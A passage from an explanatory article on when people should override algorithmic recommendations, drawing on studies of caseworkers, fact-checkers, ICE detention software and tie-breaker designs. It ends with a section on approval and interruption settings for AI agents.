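How readily a caseworker should use her one override depends on how the gains are spread across cases. Suppose half of all cases offer no gain from an override (the figures are invented). In one office, the other half each offer a gain of 10. In another, 45% of cases offer a gain of 4 and 5% offer a gain of 64. The average gain is 5 in both offices, so with two cases left, she should override the first only if it offers more than 5, the gain she can expect from waiting. She should therefore use her override on the first case half the time in the first office, but only 5% of the time in the second, where she should let the small gains go. Multiplying every gain by 1,000 would not change either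 percentage, and Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

In the model, the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would help and never makes a harmful one, so a limit can only reduce the total benefit. The model explains how a limit makes people more selective, but the vending machine result also depends on workers making some harmful overrides.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to places in shelters and housing. The researchers inferred the standard rule from the records and counted departures from it as overrides. When people had recently moved out of one type of housing, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. They also overrode most on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules might explain that timing, but it suggests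 that reviewers with a weekly quota may use it up before the most important case arrives. A limit per machine or per batch of files avoids this because the reviewer can compare all the candidates first.

### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

With a limit, the reviewer still chooses which cases to override. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, develop a method for deciding in advance which cases a person should see at all. It needs an AI that gives *calibrated* probabilities, so that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true really are true. The method has three steps:

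1. Show people the AI's estimate *x* for many cases and measure how often they decide correctly. Call this share *V*(*x*).
2. Calculate how often the AI would be right alone, which is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.
3. Automate the cases where the AI's figure is higher, and send the rest to people.

A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. If *V*(*x*) is lower than the AI's accuracy, reviewers must be overruling it too often.

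The measurements of *V* can also predict how accurate people would be under arrangements nobody has tried, including ones that hide or simplify the AI's estimate. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, not on the wording or on how the organisation selected the case.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw an estimate from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. Overall, they were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but this near tie hid a pattern:

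| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% right | 73% right |
| 57% | 57% right | 64% right |
| 81% | 81% right | 79% right |

The best division was to automate statements with an estimate below 33% or above 69%. In September 2024, the researchers tested this and four other arrangements on new participants:

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Right decisions |
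|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% |
| People | Yes | 72.3% |
| People | Simplified to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

The last arrangement was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's estimate, and 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the estimate made almost no difference once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, because the estimate gave little information about the rest.

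### Less effort on confident predictions

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true. This may be sensible, since there is less to gain from checking an answer that is almost certainly right. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lower effort made people's own information only slightly worse.

Participants were too confident in their own information. When they reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting participants to give the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. People checked least when the AI was most confident, but they still overruled it too often. An earlier study found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little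 weight but were not overconfident, so training that helps one group may not help another.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how the best division of cases between people and AI would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The share of cases sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the new division would be only 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. If people decided every case with the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

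That calculation involved no new participants. It assumes that people would do as well on statements where Sol has low confidence as they did on statements where GPT-4o had low confidence. This may overestimate people, because a statement on which a better model still has low confidence after a web search is probably harder for them as well. But the participants were not experts and had little information that the model lacked, so a loan officer who has spoken to the applicant might beat a confident model more often than they did.

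This method also depends on the AI being well calibrated. At the child-abuse hotline, the software fault turned some high scores into low ones. A system that automated low scores would have closed those cases without anyone looking at the family's records. An organisation that uses this method should therefore keep sending people a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident, both to check that it is still calibrated and to collect new data for estimating *V*.

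### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie, so neither person has to decide whether to trust the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. It compared this with the usual arrangement, where one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The study used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest, and simulated the tie-breaker method by combining the AI's answer with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people. The method was more accurate in all ten datasets,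 by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it used roughly 1.2 to 1.5 human judgements per case instead of one.

The difference comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagree. These are the average results per 100 cases:

| | Cases | Right with advice | Right with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
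| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their first answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often. A reviewer who only breaks ties may avoid this problem because they have no first answer to defend.

By the same averages, following the AI in every disagreement would also have been right 21 times, without needing a second person. The tree therefore has a clearer advantage over giving advice than over full automation, though it did beat the AI alone in some datasets.

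The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, advice would be more accurate overall once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. This could happen if an AI breaks down without anyone noticing, like the one in the heart-sound experiment.

### When advice beats a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues use a simple model to show when each arrangement is better. Let $p_H$ be the accuracy of a person alone and $p_{AI}$ the AI's accuracy, and suppose that all judgements are independent. The tree's accuracy is

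$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers the cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover the cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker picks the correct answer, which happens with probability $p_H$.

With advice, the outcome depends on how people respond when the AI contradicts them. Let *HR* be the share of correct contradicting advice that they accept, and *FAR* the share of incorrect contradicting advice that they accept. The accuracy is then

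$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-FAR) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,HR$$

The model comes from *signal detection theory*, which separates the ability to distinguish good advice from bad from the general tendency to accept advice:

$$d' = z(HR) - z(FAR), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(HR) + z(FAR)]$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a positive *c* means the person tends to reject advice.

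Take two reviewers. The stubborn one accepts 34% of correct contradicting advice and 20% of incorrect advice, as in the averages above, so her *d′* is about 0.4. The more discerning one accepts 80% and 40%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1 and a slight tendency to accept advice. The formulas give these accuracies:

| Person alone | AI alone | Tree | Advice, stubborn reviewer | Advice, discerning reviewer |
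|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| 51% | 87% | 69.5% | 64.2% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 93.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% |

In the first row, the tree is much better than advice for the stubborn reviewer and slightly worse for the discerning one. The second row uses accuracies from a dataset on fake hotel reviews. There the tie-breaker is little better than chance, so the best policy is to follow the AI. When the AI also explained its advice, the tree did worse than advice in three conditions, all from that dataset. In the third row, people are so much better than the AI that both reviewers would do better without advice, and a second skilled judgement helps a lot.

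The model correctly predicted which arrangement would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. But the table is probably too favourable to the tree, because real judgements are not independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 53% of cases, which suggests that people and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. The people in the datasets also didn't know that their answers would break a tie. Someone who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may look more carefully, or may guess which to trust.

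### Narrowing the choices

An organisation can also restrict what a reviewer may choose instead of the recommendation. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a system that removes the options the AI rates worst and lets a person choose among the rest (*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*).

They tested it on 1,600 people who played a game about containing a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out. The AI scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only squares whose scores were within a margin *ε* of the best one. The system also raised the scores of the other squares slightly at random. The player could choose any burning square when *ε* was 1, but usually had to accept the AI's first choice when *ε* was 0.

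Players did best with a margin of around 0.1. Measured by how many squares caught fire, they did about 30% better than people who chose freely and about 2% better than the AI alone. The researchers also developed a method for finding the best margin. It tests the middle of each range of values, discards ranges that do badly, and splits the others in half.

This arrangement lets a player reject the AI's first choice but blocks the most extreme substitutions. If a system recommended a $10,000 loan, for example, a loan officer might be able to offer anything between $8,000 and $14,000, but not $40,000. That would prevent some expensive mistakes, but it would also prevent the right decision if the system badly undervalued an option because it lacked a crucial fact, which is when the reviewer's private information matters most. The game didn't test this risk, because the AI could see the state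 of the fire. An organisation could let reviewers go outside the range with a colleague's approval.

The 2% advantage over the AI is small and may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of dozens of margins. They describe the game as a toy and would like to see the system tested on real tasks.

### A supervisor's approval

Many organisations require a supervisor to approve front-line staff's overrides of a recommendation, or let the supervisor reverse them afterwards. American immigration detention shows how this can end up allowing overrides in one direction but not the other.

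US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to recommend whether officers should detain or release someone. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a change ICE made to the software on 5 June 2017. Until then, the software could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. Afterwards it never recommended release, referred about two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

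Hausman compares decisions just before and just after the change, and estimates that the change cut the chance of release from about 10% to about 5%. Officers could have prevented this drop by overriding more of the new detention recommendations, but they did so only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

Even before the change, officers rarely used their discretion to release people. They rejected almost none of the recommendations to detain but well over half of the recommendations to release. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the detention recommendations they received. Hausman suggests that officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because they answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent.

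The study doesn't show whether the reversed releases were mistakes. Supervisors may have stopped some dangerous releases, or they may have enforced a policy of detaining more people whatever the risk. Selective labels make the two hard to tell apart.

A supervisor can also appear to improve decisions without having any insight into individual cases. Take the reviewer from the earlier example who makes 50 right vetoes and 90 wrong ones in 1,000 cases:

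| Supervisor | Right vetoes that stand | Wrong vetoes that stand | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Approves 80% of right vetoes and 30% of wrong ones | 40 | 27 | 913 |
| Approves 30% of all vetoes at random | 15 | 27 | 888 |
| Approves none | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Both the random supervisor and the one who blocks everything improve the total, because this reviewer's vetoes do more harm than good. An organisation has to check the vetoes a supervisor blocked, as well as those she approved, to find out whether she adds anything. Even a perfect supervisor who sees only vetoes would not correct the 50 errors the reviewer missed.

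Requiring approval doesn't always suppress overrides. Call workers at the child-abuse hotline also needed approval, yet they overrode about a third of the mandatory labels. The approval rule probably matters less than whether supervisors expect staff to disagree with the tool.

Making an action more troublesome can also improve people's decisions about when to take it. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on New York police, who made fewer street stops and found contraband in more of their searches when they had to complete additional paperwork for each stop. The small extra effort of writing reasons for overrides may likewise discourage the least justified ones first.

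### Override rights based on skill

Reviewers differ in how well they override, as the bail judges did, but the evidence is mixed on whether giving override rights only to the good ones would help. In a simulation based on the vending machine experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a personalised override policy would increase the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. But Agarwal and colleagues found that tailoring the division of cases to each fact-checker would barely improve accuracy, even though they could predict some of the differences between fact-checkers.

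The hybrid confirmation tree suggests using the best people as tie-breakers instead. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues ranked people by their unaided accuracy and divided them into three equal groups. They then compared each group's accuracy in the tree with its accuracy when the same people received AI advice:

| First person | Low-scoring tie-breaker | Middle | High-scoring tie-breaker |
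|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | −1.0 points | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High-scoring | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The tree works much better than giving advice if the tie-breaker is strong, but worse if the tie-breaker is weak. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every scan and save its senior doctors for disagreements. The gains are probably overstated, though, because the researchers appear to have used the same unaided answers to rank people and to simulate the tree. Lucky answers that helped some people rank highly would then also have raised the tree's measured accuracy.

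Luck is a bigger problem when an organisation uses past overrides to decide who keeps the right to make them. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers. Ten are good, with a true veto precision of 60%, and the other 90 have a true precision of 40%. The company checks a number of vetoes by each reviewer and grants override rights to everyone who was right more than half the time:

| | 20 vetoes checked per person | 100 vetoes checked per person |
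|---|---|---|
| Good reviewers who pass | 7.6 of 10 | 9.7 of 10 |
| Poor reviewers who pass | 11.5 of 90 | 1.5 of 90 |
| Share of override rights that go to poor reviewers | 60% | 13% |

When reviewers are judged on 20 vetoes each, most of those who pass are poor reviewers who were lucky, because there are so many poor reviewers that even a small share of them outnumbers the good ones. Veto precision is low for the same reason when few recommendations are wrong. Judging them on 100 vetoes works much better, but a reviewer who vetoes 14% of recommendations needs about 700 cases to produce that many. At ten cases a week, that takes more than a year, and by then the company may have replaced the AI.

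An organisation can reduce the problem by pulling each person's score towards the group average, more strongly for people with few cases. It should also compare people on similar cases, since a reviewer who gets the hardest files may look worse than she is. And it needs to keep measuring reviewers who fail and lose the right to override, because they produce no more vetoes to check and so can't show that they have improved. It could let them record what they would have done, without acting on it, and check those entries later.

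### Permission requests from AI agents

Software for AI agents often lets users choose between approving each action in advance and letting the agent work while they watch and interrupt it. Approving each action is a form of management by consent, and interrupting is closer to management by exception.

Asking users to approve every action uses up their attention on harmless ones. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the user has a fixed amount of time to check them. If she has to approve all 1,000, she rushes and catches 3 of the harmful ones. If the software requests approval only for the 100 actions it rates riskiest, which include 8 of the harmful ones, she can spend ten times as long on each. If she catches 70% of those 8, she stops five or six harmful actions, although she never sees the other two.

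The result depends on how well the software identifies risky actions. If its 100 requests contained only 4 of the 10 harmful actions, the same user would stop fewer than 3, slightly fewer than if she had skimmed all the requests. A developer could measure this by planting harmless test actions that look dangerous, then counting how many of them the software flags and how many of them users block. Neither the share of requests that users approve nor an override rate would measure this.

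Interrupting an agent suits mistakes that the user can still undo. If the agent takes the wrong approach to a piece of code, the user can stop it after ten minutes and restore the old version, but she can't take back an email to a customer or recover a deleted backup. Users can reasonably stop approving routine edits, but the software should still wait for consent before an irreversible action. For other actions, users can only step in if they are watching, and the software needs to show its progress clearly enough for them to notice a problem in time.
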